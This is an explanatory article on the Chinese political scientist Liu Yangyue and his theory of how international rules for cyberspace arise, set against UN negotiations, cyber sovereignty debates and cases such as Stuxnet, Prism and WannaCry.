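# Liu Yangyue on how international rules for cyberspace security are made

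## Who is Liu Yangyue, and which international rules does he write about?

Liu Yangyue (刘杨钺) is a Chinese political scientist who studies how the internet changes relations between states and how states try to govern it. Some of the rules he writes about cover what governments may do to one another through computer networks, such as whether one state may disable another's power grid in peacetime. Others cover who has authority over the networks themselves, such as who decides how the internet's address system runs. Governments have discussed such rules at the United Nations since 1998. By early 2017, when Liu finished the article setting out his theory of order in cyberspace, they had agreed on eleven voluntary norms but no treaty.

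### Career and writings

Liu Yangyue is an associate professor in the college for humanities and social sciences at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's biographical page *Liu Yangyue*. The page is undated, so his rank or department may have changed.

NUDT belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It trains officers and does military research, and abroad it is best known for its Tianhe supercomputers, two of which have ranked as the fastest in the world. Liu's 2017 article acknowledges military research funding. Despite his post and this funding, his articles are not statements of military policy. He publishes in academic journals under his own name, and Chinese military writers disagree about the subject. *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order*, an American analysis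 of PLA views published by the Jamestown Foundation, describes several theorists who accept the need for basic "cyber rules" and for some form of cyber arms control. Some of the writers it covers want China to compete hard over norms, while others urge more cooperation.

Liu studied domestic politics before he turned to international rules. In his doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, *Competitive political regime and internet control*, he compared Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, which all hold contested elections but differ greatly in how democratic they are. He argued that the type of regime does not directly determine how far a government controls the internet. In the 2014 book version, which has the same title, he examined why a democracy may adopt controls while a more authoritarian government leaves the internet free.

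His writings on the internet and international politics include:

- 2012: "The Rise of China and Global Internet Governance", an article in English.
- 2013: "网络空间'再主权化'与国际网络治理的未来" (The "re-sovereignisation" of cyberspace and the future of international internet governance), with Yang Yixin, in the journal 国际论坛, no. 6.
- 2014: *Competitive Political Regime and Internet Control*, the book on Southeast Asia.
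- 2016: "网络空间国际冲突与战略稳定性" (International conflict in cyberspace and strategic stability), in 外交评论, no. 4.
- 2017: "重思网络技术对国际体系变革的影响" (Rethinking the impact of network technology on change in the international system), in 国际展望, no. 4.

None of these titles refers to a UN negotiation, and Liu does not mention the UN expert groups by name in the 2017 article. He writes more generally about how states, companies and technical bodies divide authority over networks. Readers who want to compare his theory with UN diplomacy have to make the connection themselves, and they need some background on that diplomacy to do so.

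### Norms and treaties

A norm is a shared expectation about how the members of a group should behave. The cyber norms that governments negotiate at the UN are voluntary and usually not legally binding, so ignoring one does not in itself break the law. A state that does so may damage its reputation, draw diplomatic protests or make it easier for other governments to justify sanctions, but it may also face no consequences. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, normally by signature and ratification. If a state then breaches the treaty, it violates international law, and the injured state may demand that the conduct stop, claim reparation and, within limits, take countermeasures.

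The Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty, requires its parties to criminalize hacking and computer fraud and to assist one another's investigations. By contrast, no parliament ratified the promise Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks for commercial advantage. Two months later, G20 leaders adopted much the same language, and an agreement between two governments began to look like a general expectation.

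Under customary international law, a practice becomes binding without a treaty if states follow it widely and believe the law requires it. A voluntary norm can become binding in this way over the years, which is one reason diplomats fight over the wording of non-binding documents. In the UN talks, "norm" mostly refers only to voluntary rules, but the word is used more loosely elsewhere. NATO CCDCOE, the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, published a book on how different types of norms for state behaviour in cyberspace interact, using "norm" in a wider sense that includes legal rules.

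### Two ideas of who should govern

An older disagreement about who should make the rules underlay the negotiations. Under the multi-stakeholder model, governments share the governance of the internet with companies, technical bodies and civil society. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates domain names and network addresses, and engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force write many of the technical standards. Governments advise ICANN but do not run it. However, the United States had a special position for most of ICANN's history, so critics could fairly question how shared the arrangement had been. ICANN managed the core of the address system under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which the US government let lapse only on 1 October 2016.

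Cyber sovereignty is the rival idea, and China is its best-known advocate. In the statement *网络主权* (2020), Wuhan University and eight other Chinese institutions define it as the natural extension of state sovereignty into cyberspace. In their view, a state has supreme authority over the network facilities, users, conduct and data within its borders, and exercises it independently of outsiders. From this they derive a state's rights to choose its own model of governance without foreign interference, to legislate, and to take part as an equal in writing international rules. The statement was published three years after Liu's article and is not evidence of his own opinion.

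Every government regulates networks on its own territory, as the Chinese institutions point out, and the domestic dispute is over how far regulation may go, especially of speech. The claim to an equal say abroad conflicts more directly with the multi-stakeholder model, because it gives governments the main role in writing global rules and leaves companies and engineers a smaller one. Governments split over a similar question in Dubai in December 2012, at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. Eighty-nine states signed a revised telecommunications treaty, but fifty-five did not, including the United States, whose officials objected that the text could lead to government control of the internet.

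### The UN talks up to early 2017

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution on information technology and international security. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote that December, as resolution 53/70. The resolution committed states to little, inviting them to send in their views on the problem, on basic definitions and on whether to develop international principles. Russia hoped to go further, towards a treaty limiting "information weapons". American officials saw no need for one and suspected that it would restrict the flow of information.

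That suspicion centered on a difference in terms. Western governments used "cyber security" to mean protecting networks and data from intrusion, while Russia and China used "information security", which also covers content that a government considers a threat to its stability. A pledge to respect another state's "information security" can therefore mean either a promise not to attack its power stations or a promise to help silence its dissidents.

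From 2004 the main negotiating body was the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small group of states that met in successive rounds. Its members worked by consensus, so any one of them could block a report.

| Round | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 15 | No agreed report |
| 2009–2010 | 15 | Short report calling for more dialogue on norms |
| 2012–2013 | 15 | Agreement that international law applies |
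| 2014–2015 | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | 25 | Still negotiating in early 2017 |

The experts in the first round could not agree on how to describe the military use of information technology or whether to discuss content. In 2005 the United States voted against Russia's annual resolution. Under Obama, it joined the sponsors in 2010.

The breakthrough came in 2013, when experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council, including China and Russia, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace. They also affirmed in their report that state sovereignty applies to a state's cyber activities and to its jurisdiction over infrastructure on its territory, so each side got something it wanted. The experts included two reservations that cover the whole later argument: how the rules apply needed further study, and states might develop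 additional norms over time because the technology has unusual features.

In 2015 the next group produced the eleven norms. Under some of them, states should not damage another state's critical infrastructure, harm the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Under others, states should protect their own critical infrastructure, help a state whose infrastructure is under attack, keep supply chains secure, report software vulnerabilities responsibly, cooperate against criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, and weigh all the relevant information before blaming anyone for an attack. The remaining norm is a general call to cooperate. Only twenty states had negotiated the report, but in December 2015 the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by it.

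It is less clear how much the norms restrain governments. The one on critical infrastructure covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that considers its operation lawful, for instance in wartime, can carry it out and still claim to support the norm. The norm therefore depends on what the law forbids, a question the experts had set aside in 2013 and made little progress on in 2015. Their 2015 report includes the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without naming the law of armed conflict, from which they come. It also refers to a right of states to take measures recognised in the Charter, without using the word "self-defence". The United States had wanted plainer language, but China and others resisted it.

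### A code of conduct and a manual

Governments and lawyers were also drafting their own texts outside the expert groups. There was enough activity for Kavanagh, Maurer and Tikk-Ringas (2014) to devote a whole review, *与信息通信技术相关进程&大事的基本回顾*, to the processes and events of 2011 to 2013 alone. Two documents came to represent the opposing approaches.

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN Secretary-General a draft International Code of Conduct for Information Security. States that subscribed would promise not to use information technology for hostile acts or aggression and not to spread information weapons. They would also cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. This last commitment drew most of the Western criticism, because a government could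 apply it to almost any opposition. The sponsors, by then joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised version in January 2015. They dropped the reference to information weapons and added a pledge not to use networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs. The new text also recognised that the rights people have offline deserve protection online, and proposed that all states play the same role in governing the internet. Adherence was voluntary in both versions.

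About twenty legal experts, led by Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, wrote the Tallinn Manual at the invitation of the NATO centre in Tallinn. Published in 2013, it contains 95 rules, with commentary, on how the existing law on the use of force and on armed conflict applies to cyber operations. A cyber operation counts as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. By this test, opening a dam's gates by remote command and flooding the valley below is a use of force, as bombing the dam would be, but copying a ministry's emails is not, however much harm it does.

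The manual gave government lawyers a detailed text to work from when the UN groups had offered only a few paragraphs, though it is neither binding nor NATO doctrine. The first team was almost entirely Western. The organisers recruited more widely for the second edition, including one expert from China, Huang Zhixiong of Wuhan University. That edition appeared in February 2017, with 154 rules, and also covered peacetime operations. Sovereignty is prominent in it, as it is in Chinese diplomacy. The experts treated sovereignty mainly as protection against intrusions by other states, whereas Chinese diplomats also use it to support a state's control over its own networks and its claim to a voice in global governance.

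### Existing law or new law

By the middle of the decade, the two sides had settled into their positions. Western governments wanted to apply existing law to cyberspace, supplemented by voluntary norms, while Russia and China wanted new rules written for it.

Western governments' case against a new treaty is partly practical. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the technology would overtake them. Compliance is also far harder to verify than with missiles, because satellites cannot count malicious code and the same tools serve attack and defence. Another concern is that calling for new law may suggest that no law applies until it arrives. Western governments also feared that a treaty on "information security" would legitimise censorship internationally.

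Huang Zhixiong makes a careful case for the other side in *国际法在网络空间的适用*. He sees real progress since 2013 but wide disagreement over which parts of international law apply and how. Western states, he argues, choose from existing law according to their own interests, and mainly stress human rights law and the rules on force. He wants states to apply existing law in a balanced and moderately cautious way, and he thinks specially written rules are becoming more important. He traces the dispute to ideology, values and competing interests, and advises China to take an active part in rule-making to gain influence over the resulting order. This candid advice suggests that if the Western preference for existing law is self-interested, the Chinese preference for new law may be too.

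Others doubt that the two positions exclude each other. In *网络空间全球治理* (2020), Xu Peixi draws partly on discussions held after Liu's article. He reports that official voices from the United States, Australia and Germany ruled out new law, while most other people accepted that the talks would end in a treaty. He cites, among others, the French researcher Frédérick Douzet and Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation, who see voluntary norms gradually becoming binding law. Similarly, the legal scholar Ju Meng argues that non-binding documents fill gaps left by treaties and custom, and so prepare the way for new treaties and custom. This path is plausible, but nothing compels states to follow it, and some governments may like voluntary norms because they can stay voluntary.

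The record up to 2017 does not fit the formula well. The sponsors of the code of conduct wanted new rules, but the code they proposed was voluntary. Western governments defended existing law, then helped write eleven new norms. Whether rules should be new and whether they should be binding are separate questions. Answering them does not settle who should have the authority to write the rules, which is the question closest to Liu's own work. In early 2017 the experts of the fifth group were still trying to agree on how international law applies.

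## How does he think order and rules arise in cyberspace?

In his 2017 article, Liu argues that network technology is changing the international system only to a limited extent. He divides the system into three parts and looks for change in each. He discusses rules mainly under the first part, where he asks how authority is arranged and why a state would accept it.

### Waltz's three parts

Liu adapts the three parts from Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who founded the neorealist school with *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz held that states with very different governments behave alike because the system they belong to puts the same pressures on them. Xia's *L'imaginaire cybernétique* names the two elements that define this system in Waltz's theory: the ordering principle, or how authority is arranged among the members, and the distribution of capabilities among the main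 ones. Waltz had another element, the functions that different members perform, such as the separate jobs of courts and armies inside a country. He set this element aside for international politics because he treated states as alike, since they have no government above them and must each provide their own defence, law and revenue.

Liu brings it back in a changed form, asking what type of actor makes up the system so he can consider whether hackers or individuals now matter as states do. For the ordering principle, Waltz allowed only anarchy, in which nobody is entitled to command, and hierarchy, in which somebody is. Liu adds polyarchy (多元制), in which several kinds of actor share authority and none has exclusive control, and he finds all three orders in cyberspace at once.

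Liu gives up some predictive power for a better description. Waltz kept his categories few because he wanted to derive behaviour from structure. If three orders operate side by side, we cannot predict how a state will behave from the ordering principle alone. We first have to know which part of cyberspace it is acting in.

### Three orders side by side

His examples of anarchy are the dark web and Bitcoin. Dark web sites depend on software such as Tor, which hides the location of both visitor and host by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. No registry can cancel the sites' addresses. Bitcoin has no central bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of the same ledger, and a change to the rules takes effect only on those whose operators install it. This kind of anarchy still has many rules, but people who dislike them can leave. In August 2017, a minority did so and started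 a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash, after a long quarrel over how many transactions each block of the ledger should hold.

It is less clear whether these examples apply to relations between states. Individuals and firms run the Bitcoin network, whereas Waltz's anarchy exists among governments. Governments also intervene in both places when they care enough. American agents shut down the drug market Silk Road and arrested its founder in October 2013, and Chinese regulators ordered the country's Bitcoin exchanges to close in September 2017.

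Liu takes the concept of polyarchy from Mark Raymond and Laura DeNardis, two scholars of internet governance, and his table lists four functions it applies to: resources, standards, content and security. Resources include the names and addresses that ICANN manages. A technical standard only matters if manufacturers adopt it. A social media post has to comply with both national law and the platform's terms of service.

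Authority over security can be just as divided. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis 2016) opens with a dispute between Apple and the US government. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to get around the security features of an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. Apple refused, arguing that breaking the encryption of one phone would undermine everyone's. The government withdrew its suit after the FBI hired an outside party to open the phone, which left the question of principle unresolved. Liu thinks the way authority is now shared is unfair, but he still counts it as an order.

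Liu sees hierarchy growing in military matters. There are signs of this in alliances. NATO's members agreed in 2014 that a cyber attack could trigger their mutual defence clause, which extends American protection of the smaller members into cyberspace. The claim that hierarchy is growing is the boldest in the article, and it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the change is limited. By Waltz's standard, a move from anarchy to hierarchy would be the deepest change an international system can undergo. Liu can call the change limited only if the hierarchy is partial, or if it repeats in cyberspace an existing ranking of states based on military and economic power.

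### Why a state would accept authority

Liu draws on the political scientist Ian Hurd to explain the sources of authority. In a 1999 article, Hurd distinguished three reasons why anyone obeys a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and the belief that the rule is right and ought to be obeyed. Liu adapts these into three conditions of authority: coercion, common interest and legitimacy. For example, a state may keep to a rule against attacking power grids because a stronger state would retaliate, because its own grid is just as exposed, or because its leaders have come to think such attacks are wrong.

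In Hurd's scheme, agreement on norms falls under legitimacy. If states have accepted a norm, a leading power that enforces it can appeal to more than its own strength, and weaker states can hold that power to the same norm. This suggests that power and interest first push behaviour in some direction and agreement then makes the result more durable, although the scheme does not require that order.

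A hierarchy can, in principle, rest on both American coercion and legitimacy. Most people obey the police for both reasons, and a police force that people accept needs to use less force. But legitimacy requires those being policed to accept the hierarchy, and in cyberspace some of the most important states do not. According to the Jamestown Foundation analysis, the PLA suspects that the United States wants rules in order to reinforce its strategic advantage, and Chinese military writers have described even the Tallinn Manual as a sign of hostile intent. This suspicion makes the PLA less willing to constrain its own operations.

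Liu has used similar language. *On the Asymmetric Advantages of Cyberwarfare*, a study of the NUDT journal 国防科技, lists a 2014 article by Du Yanyun and Liu among those that write of American "internet hegemony" (网络霸权), a term of condemnation in Chinese. States that see an order as hegemony may give in to its coercion, but they do not accept it as legitimate. An American-led hierarchy may therefore exist within NATO, whose members want the protection, but not between the United States and China. If so, Liu has described an alliance more than cyberspace as a whole.

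### Stuxnet and restraint

A rule against attacks can work only if states sometimes hold back when they could strike. Liu thinks states can hold back, and he reads Stuxnet as evidence. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, though neither government has officially acknowledged doing so.

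The code gives his reading some support. The worm checked every computer it reached for a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers, and did no deliberate damage where it found none. Its developers also programmed it to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cyber security, said it looked as though a team of Washington lawyers had overseen the work. Lawyers would have had in mind the law of armed conflict, which forbids indiscriminate attacks.

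However, secrecy called for the same design, since a worm that broke machines at random would have been discovered much sooner. The worm also spread beyond its target. Shen Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2018), in *Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace and a Proposed Model of Cyber Deterrence*, report that infections in 154 countries besides Iran made up more than 40 percent of the total, and that modified versions later hit other systems. The attackers largely showed restraint if that means limiting physical damage, but not if it means staying out of the networks of uninvolved countries.

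Shen and Jiang, both at Fudan University, also see restraint among rival states, but they explain it mostly by the difficulty and risk of attacking. An attack like Stuxnet requires detailed intelligence about an industrial system, a way into a network cut off from the internet, and repeated trials, which for Stuxnet meant having centrifuges to practise on. The more people take part and the longer they prepare, the more likely a leak becomes. Each attack shows the victim which weaknesses to repair, so the next one is harder. The damage may also spread back to the attacker, especially when the two economies are as closely linked as those of China and the United States. They conclude that large cyber attacks are to some extent self-deterring, even without a norm.

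Political circumstances may also matter. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the useful question is how cyber capabilities escalate a conflict under particular geopolitical conditions. One of their mechanisms is pressure release, in which a cyber operation gives leaders a way to act without using armed force. Stuxnet is a good example, because American officials reportedly hoped it would dissuade Israel from bombing Natanz. Their wish to avoid a war did not mean that they accepted a norm against sabotage.

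What followed does not look like a norm taking hold either. In August 2012 a virus called Shamoon wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, thirty-five thousand of them according to Finnemore and Hollis, or nearly three-quarters of the company's machines. American officials blamed Iran. Chen Yao (2024), in *伊朗与以色列网络空间冲突的演进、动因及影响*, writes that the cyber conflict between Iran and Israel has grown fiercer since Stuxnet and has done real damage. In Chen's view, two things limit its intensity while encouraging both sides to continue: cyber attacks do not provoke large-scale military retaliation, and there is no international supervision.

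To show that a norm restrained a government, we would need a case where it rejected an easy and safe attack because it thought the attack improper. The nearest known case is from 2003, when Bush administration officials considered a cyber attack to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts but dropped the plan, reportedly for fear of causing financial havoc well beyond Iraq. Even then, it is hard to tell whether principle or the practical consequences stopped them. Stuxnet is weaker evidence still, because that attack went ahead, and years before governments agreed on the eleven UN norms.

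### Individuals and hacker groups

Liu uses Edward Snowden and Anonymous as cases for the second part of the system, the type of actor. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists thousands of secret documents about its surveillance in 2013. Anonymous is a name that loosely connected hackers adopt for joint campaigns. In December 2010, people using the name flooded the websites of PayPal, Visa and MasterCard with traffic after the companies stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks.

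Both show that people without an army or a territory can embarrass powerful institutions. Snowden had a far greater effect, but much of it came through governments. Brazil and Germany took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on privacy in December 2013, and Snowden needed asylum from Russia to stay out of an American prison. The documents also revealed how much one state could collect. Du and Liu's 2014 article is among those in 国防科技 that mention Prism, one of the programmes Snowden exposed. The journal's writers often cite the programme as proof that Washington was already exploiting its superiority.

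Anonymous had more limited means. Flooding a website with traffic is cheap and takes little skill, but as Shen and Jiang point out, it only interrupts access and causes no physical damage. In July 2011, the FBI arrested fourteen people over the PayPal attack. These cases support the view that network technology has added actors to the system without displacing states. Large technology companies would be a harder test of that view, because they own much of the infrastructure that states now depend on.

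### Strong states and weak ones

Liu's evidence on the third part, capability, comes from a study of cyber conflict he published in 2016. He found that strong and weak states start such conflicts about equally often, but that the stronger side launches most of the advanced persistent attacks. In these attacks, a skilled and well-funded intruder enters a chosen network and stays there, often for months. If cyber weapons made weak states equal to strong ones, we would expect weak states to use the most effective weapons at least as often as strong states do.

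The study's dataset, period and case numbers have not been traced, and the result could depend heavily on them. Lists of cyber incidents include only those that someone noticed, attributed and made public, so the most skilled intruders are the least likely to appear. It also matters whether "stronger" means stronger than the opponent or strong in general, since China counts as the stronger side against Vietnam but was the weaker one against the United States.

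*On the Asymmetric Advantages of Cyberwarfare* describes a debate over whether cyber war is a weapon of the weak. Some Western writers say it is, because it is cheap to enter, advanced countries depend most on vulnerable networks, and cyber weapons can achieve strategic effects by themselves. Others answer that serious attacks need large resources, that strong states can afford better defences, and that a cyber attack gives only a passing advantage unless conventional force follows. Liu's first finding fits the idea of low barriers to entry, while his second fits the sceptics' view. Shen and Jiang go further than Liu and argue that the technology has widened the gap between strong and weak states.

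In their 2014 article, Liu and Du had already judged China to be in a weak position overall, despite its progress in supercomputers and satellite positioning. They warned that the country's four major banks ran Cisco equipment in their data centres, and that the American company also supplied much of the equipment in customs offices, railways, civil aviation and the oil industry. This dependence, which has little to do with who can write the best malicious code, gives a practical reason to doubt that the internet had overturned the ranking of states.

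### How norms are built

In his theory, Liu explains why states might accept a rule but says less about how one state gets others to accept it. Finnemore and Hollis concentrate on the second question. They define a norm as applying to actors with a given identity, so it always belongs to some group, such as states, banks or software engineers. They complain that most cyber norm projects treat norms as products and focus on their wording, when much depends on who promotes a norm, where, and how.

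In their account, a norm can begin with an entrepreneur, a person or organisation that campaigns for it, or with a habit that people gradually come to regard as proper. It then spreads through incentives, persuasion and socialisation. Incentives, such as trade benefits or the threat of sanctions, make compliance more worthwhile. Persuasion changes what others believe. Socialisation relies on the wish to belong, which can lead a government to adopt a practice because respected states follow it. These three routes overlap with the conditions Liu takes from Hurd, since incentives work on fear and interest, while persuasion and socialisation can produce legitimacy.

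Part of Liu's argument about restraint could still hold if restraint becomes a habit. A state may avoid large attacks for years because they are expensive and risky. If its rivals do the same, each may come to expect restraint, and eventually to regard a breach as wrong as well as foolish. Shen and Jiang describe the first half of this process when they hope that long consultation will give states a shared understanding of what cyber attacks do, which would then constrain them. Stuxnet is not evidence that states have come to regard a breach as wrong.

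Finnemore and Hollis take a similar view to Liu on two points. They find it often inaccurate or overstated to claim that cyberspace is too new for lessons from elsewhere to apply. They also see cyber security as several problems rather than one, because protecting domain names, a company's network and a power station involves different communities with different norms. This fits well with Liu's picture of several orders side by side. The two theories differ mainly in how much weight they give to power.

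Liu's account and Finnemore and Hollis's explain different parts of the Obama–Xi promise on trade secrets. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five PLA officers for hacking American companies, and shortly before Xi's visit in September 2015 officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions. Liu's emphasis on coercion and common interest explains why China agreed then, and why the United States was the country able to bring this about. It does not explain why the promise covered commercial theft but not other espionage, or why the G20 then adopted the same distinction. We need Finnemore and Hollis's account to explain those. American officials had spent years arguing that stealing for a company's profit differs from ordinary spying, and a promise between the two largest economies gave others a standard to join.

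It is harder to say whether the promise changed behaviour. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, but it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The agreement therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have helped to keep the numbers down. FireEye named Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure as likely causes.

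## What does he object to in Western-led governance, and what does he propose?

In his 2017 article, Liu objects that the multi-stakeholder model rests on a digital divide and helps entrench Western advantages, and that American companies work closely with American intelligence agencies. He concedes that the model runs the internet from day to day and handles some shared problems well. He proposes limiting what states control alone and starting a new international dialogue.

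Liu had already written on the subject in 2012 and 2013. The title of the 2013 article includes the word "re-sovereignisation" (再主权化), whose prefix implies that states are recovering an authority they once had. That is true of telecommunications, since most governments used to own the national telephone company, but less true of the internet's address system, where only the United States originally had such authority.

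### Unequal partners

Anyone can join the mailing lists where engineers write internet standards, and ICANN does not charge for its meetings. But to have any influence, a country needs engineers with spare time, good English and a travel budget. A country with few internet users and even fewer network engineers can attend and still have little effect on the result. In 2017 the International Telecommunication Union estimated that fewer than one in five people in the least developed countries used the internet, compared with about four in five in developed countries.

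Early users of the internet also kept the resources they had received. When internet addresses seemed plentiful, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received some 16 million, more than many countries obtained later. Twelve organisations run the root servers, the computers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of these organisations are American, including NASA and a US Army laboratory. The practical advantage is smaller than it seems, because the operators have placed copies of the servers around the world, including in China.

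A dispute over the web ending ".amazon" shows how the model can look to a government outside the West. The retailer Amazon applied for the ending in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected on behalf of the Amazon region, ICANN's committee of governments advised against the application, and ICANN's board rejected it in 2014. Amazon appealed to an independent panel, which found in 2017 that the board had deferred to the governments without judging the merits itself. In 2019 the board let the company go ahead. A defender of the model would say that ICANN followed a procedure and that nobody had shown a legal right to the name, but the governments saw a foreign company prevail over several sovereign states in a dispute about their own geography.

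Liu's complaint about fixed advantages is weaker than his complaint about the divide. By the time he wrote, Huawei's engineers were among the most productive contributors to internet standards, so a Chinese company had risen within the system he criticises. Moving decisions to the UN would not remove the inequality either, since poor countries have small delegations there too, and its expert groups admitted at most twenty-five states.

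The response to Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in late 2008, illustrates what Liu concedes. Infected machines looked for instructions at new web addresses that the worm generated each day, as many as 50,000 in a later version. Microsoft, ICANN, security researchers and domain registries, including China's, formed a group to register or block the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. No treaty required this, and governments had little part in it. The group kept the creators from using most of their network, but it could not make owners clean their machines, and millions stayed infected.

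### Companies and spies

Liu's second complaint has firmer evidence. The National Security Agency used Prism, one of the programmes Snowden exposed, to obtain users' communications from nine American internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. The programme was aimed at non-Americans abroad, who had few protections under American law. If such companies also help to govern the internet, a foreign government has reason to doubt that they act independently of Washington.

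The companies did not always cooperate willingly. They handed over Prism data under legal orders, and Yahoo fought one in a secret court in 2008 until the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The NSA and its British counterpart also tapped the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad without the companies' knowledge, and Google later hurried to encrypt them. Whether a company volunteered data, obeyed an order or failed to notice a tap matters more for Liu's theory than for a user in Brazil or China. His idea of polyarchy requires companies to be separate actors, and a company that resists its government is one.

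China has the same problem. Its National Intelligence Law of June 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and assist intelligence work, and Chinese companies have much less chance of fighting an order in court. The complaint is a good reason to distrust a system that depends on any one country's companies, but not a reason to prefer one that gives governments more power over them.

### Elastic sovereignty

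Liu proposes elastic sovereignty (弹性主权), which he also calls limited sovereignty. A state would keep control of its core interests, which he identifies mainly with maintaining political order, and accept shared jurisdiction (the authority to make and enforce rules) in most other areas. The proposal would leave much of the existing polyarchy in place but reserve an area within it for the state.

The WannaCry attack, which is not Liu's example, can show how this might work. In May 2017 the worm encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. British hospitals cancelled appointments, and many of PetroChina's petrol stations could take only cash. If each state insists on exclusive authority, Britain deals with the hospitals and China with the petrol stations, but nobody has authority over the worm as a whole. Under shared jurisdiction,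 governments could agree in advance that their emergency teams may exchange samples directly and ask a hosting company in another country to shut down a server that controls an attack. Very little of this touches political order, so Liu's rule gives a clear and useful answer.

The difficulty is that WannaCry spread through a weakness in Windows that the National Security Agency had found and kept for its own use, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Earlier disclosure would have given users more time to protect themselves. But the United States regards its stock of such weaknesses as a matter of national security, and other powers regard theirs the same way. If "core interests" includes intelligence, states will cooperate on cleaning up after attacks but withhold the information that could have prevented the damage.

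Suppose a government orders a social media company to delete a post accusing a minister of corruption, saying it could set off protests. This is a question of political order, so under Liu's rule the state would decide. Other governments and the company could object but would have no part in the decision.

The rule is less clear when the author or the readers live abroad. In June 2020 the American video company Zoom, at the Chinese government's request, suspended the accounts of activists in the United States and Hong Kong who had held online meetings about the Tiananmen killings of 1989. After protests it restored them and said it would no longer let Chinese government requests affect users outside mainland China. Beijing could have called the meetings a threat to political order at home, since people on the mainland had joined them, and Washington could have replied that an American company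 was serving people on American soil. Because Liu's division is by subject, it would also need a territorial limit to settle disputes in which two states claim authority over the same conversation.

### Hao Yeli's three levels

Hao Yeli, a retired major general of the PLA, reached a similar position in the same year in *A Three-Perspective Theory of Cyber Sovereignty* (Hao, 2017). Hao starts from three actors with different aims. The state wants security and development, the citizen wants freedom, and the international community wants openness. Hao argues that disputes over sovereignty become deadlocked because each actor considers only its own interests.

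Hao proposes dividing cyberspace into three levels. The bottom level is physical infrastructure, where states should collectively give up some authority for the sake of common standards and connections. The middle level consists of platforms and the activities they carry, from trade to culture, which governments and others should administer jointly, with a balance that varies by country. The top level covers the regime, law, political security and ideology. Hao considers this level beyond challenge, but also the smallest, and warns against expanding it too far.

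Hao's approach is close to Liu's elastic sovereignty, including the special place of political order. The main difference is that Hao sorts by level and Liu by interest. Sorting by level is less precise than it looks, because one act of censorship can involve all three levels: a government decides that a subject is dangerous, a platform deletes posts about it, and network operators block foreign sites that carry them. If an act's level depends on the reason for it, the state can move almost anything to the top level. Hao is also inconsistent about the middle level, which one passage opens to many stakeholders, while a later one requires governments to lead at both the middle and the top.

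In 2013, the UN experts agreed that states have jurisdiction over infrastructure. Hao also widens that consensus, describing it as giving the state judicial power over the information the infrastructure carries, which Western governments had long resisted.

Two of Hao's claims about China can be checked. Hao says China removed local data storage requirements from its draft antiterrorism law, and takes this as a sign that it was seeking a balance between openness and security. However, the Cybersecurity Law, in force from June 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data inside the country. Hao also predicted that China would scale down its firewall, which blocks foreign websites, as security improved and trust grew. It has not done so. Hao might answer that these conditions have not been met either, but China decides for itself when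 they have, so it is not bound to do anything.

### China's paper at the UN

China gave its official view in a paper for the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), a UN negotiation on cyber security that began in 2019 and was open to all member states. China defines sovereignty in nearly the same way as Wuhan University and its partners, and lists duties as well as rights. States must not enter another country's networks without permission, spy on them or sabotage them. They must not support separatists through the internet, or knowingly let others use their territory for cyber activities that harm another state. They must also protect the lawful rights of users.

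China treats sovereignty as a binding rule, so it considers breaking into another state's systems an internationally wrongful act in itself. Britain rejects this view, while France holds a very similar one. China's ban on spying is surprising because many other governments accuse it of spying on a large scale, but it is no more surprising than American complaints about foreign hackers.

Like Hao, the Chinese government divides cyberspace into layers, but it finds a role for sovereignty in all of them:

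| Layer | What the state may do |
|---|---|
| Physical | Exercise jurisdiction over infrastructure and protect it |
| Logical | Set or adopt its own technical standards, while keeping the internet compatible |
| Application | Regulate software and data, and restrict information that harms public order |
| Social | Manage users and platforms, and keep its own system of governance |

Liu differs most clearly from China's official paper on how much authority the state should keep. He would reserve a core of cyberspace for the state and share authority over most of the rest. Under the official paper, the state starts with authority over all of it and chooses whether to cooperate. China also claims some jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has a "genuine and sufficient" link to the country, to be used with restraint and on a reciprocal basis. Chinese officials could have used that clause to justify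 the request to Zoom.

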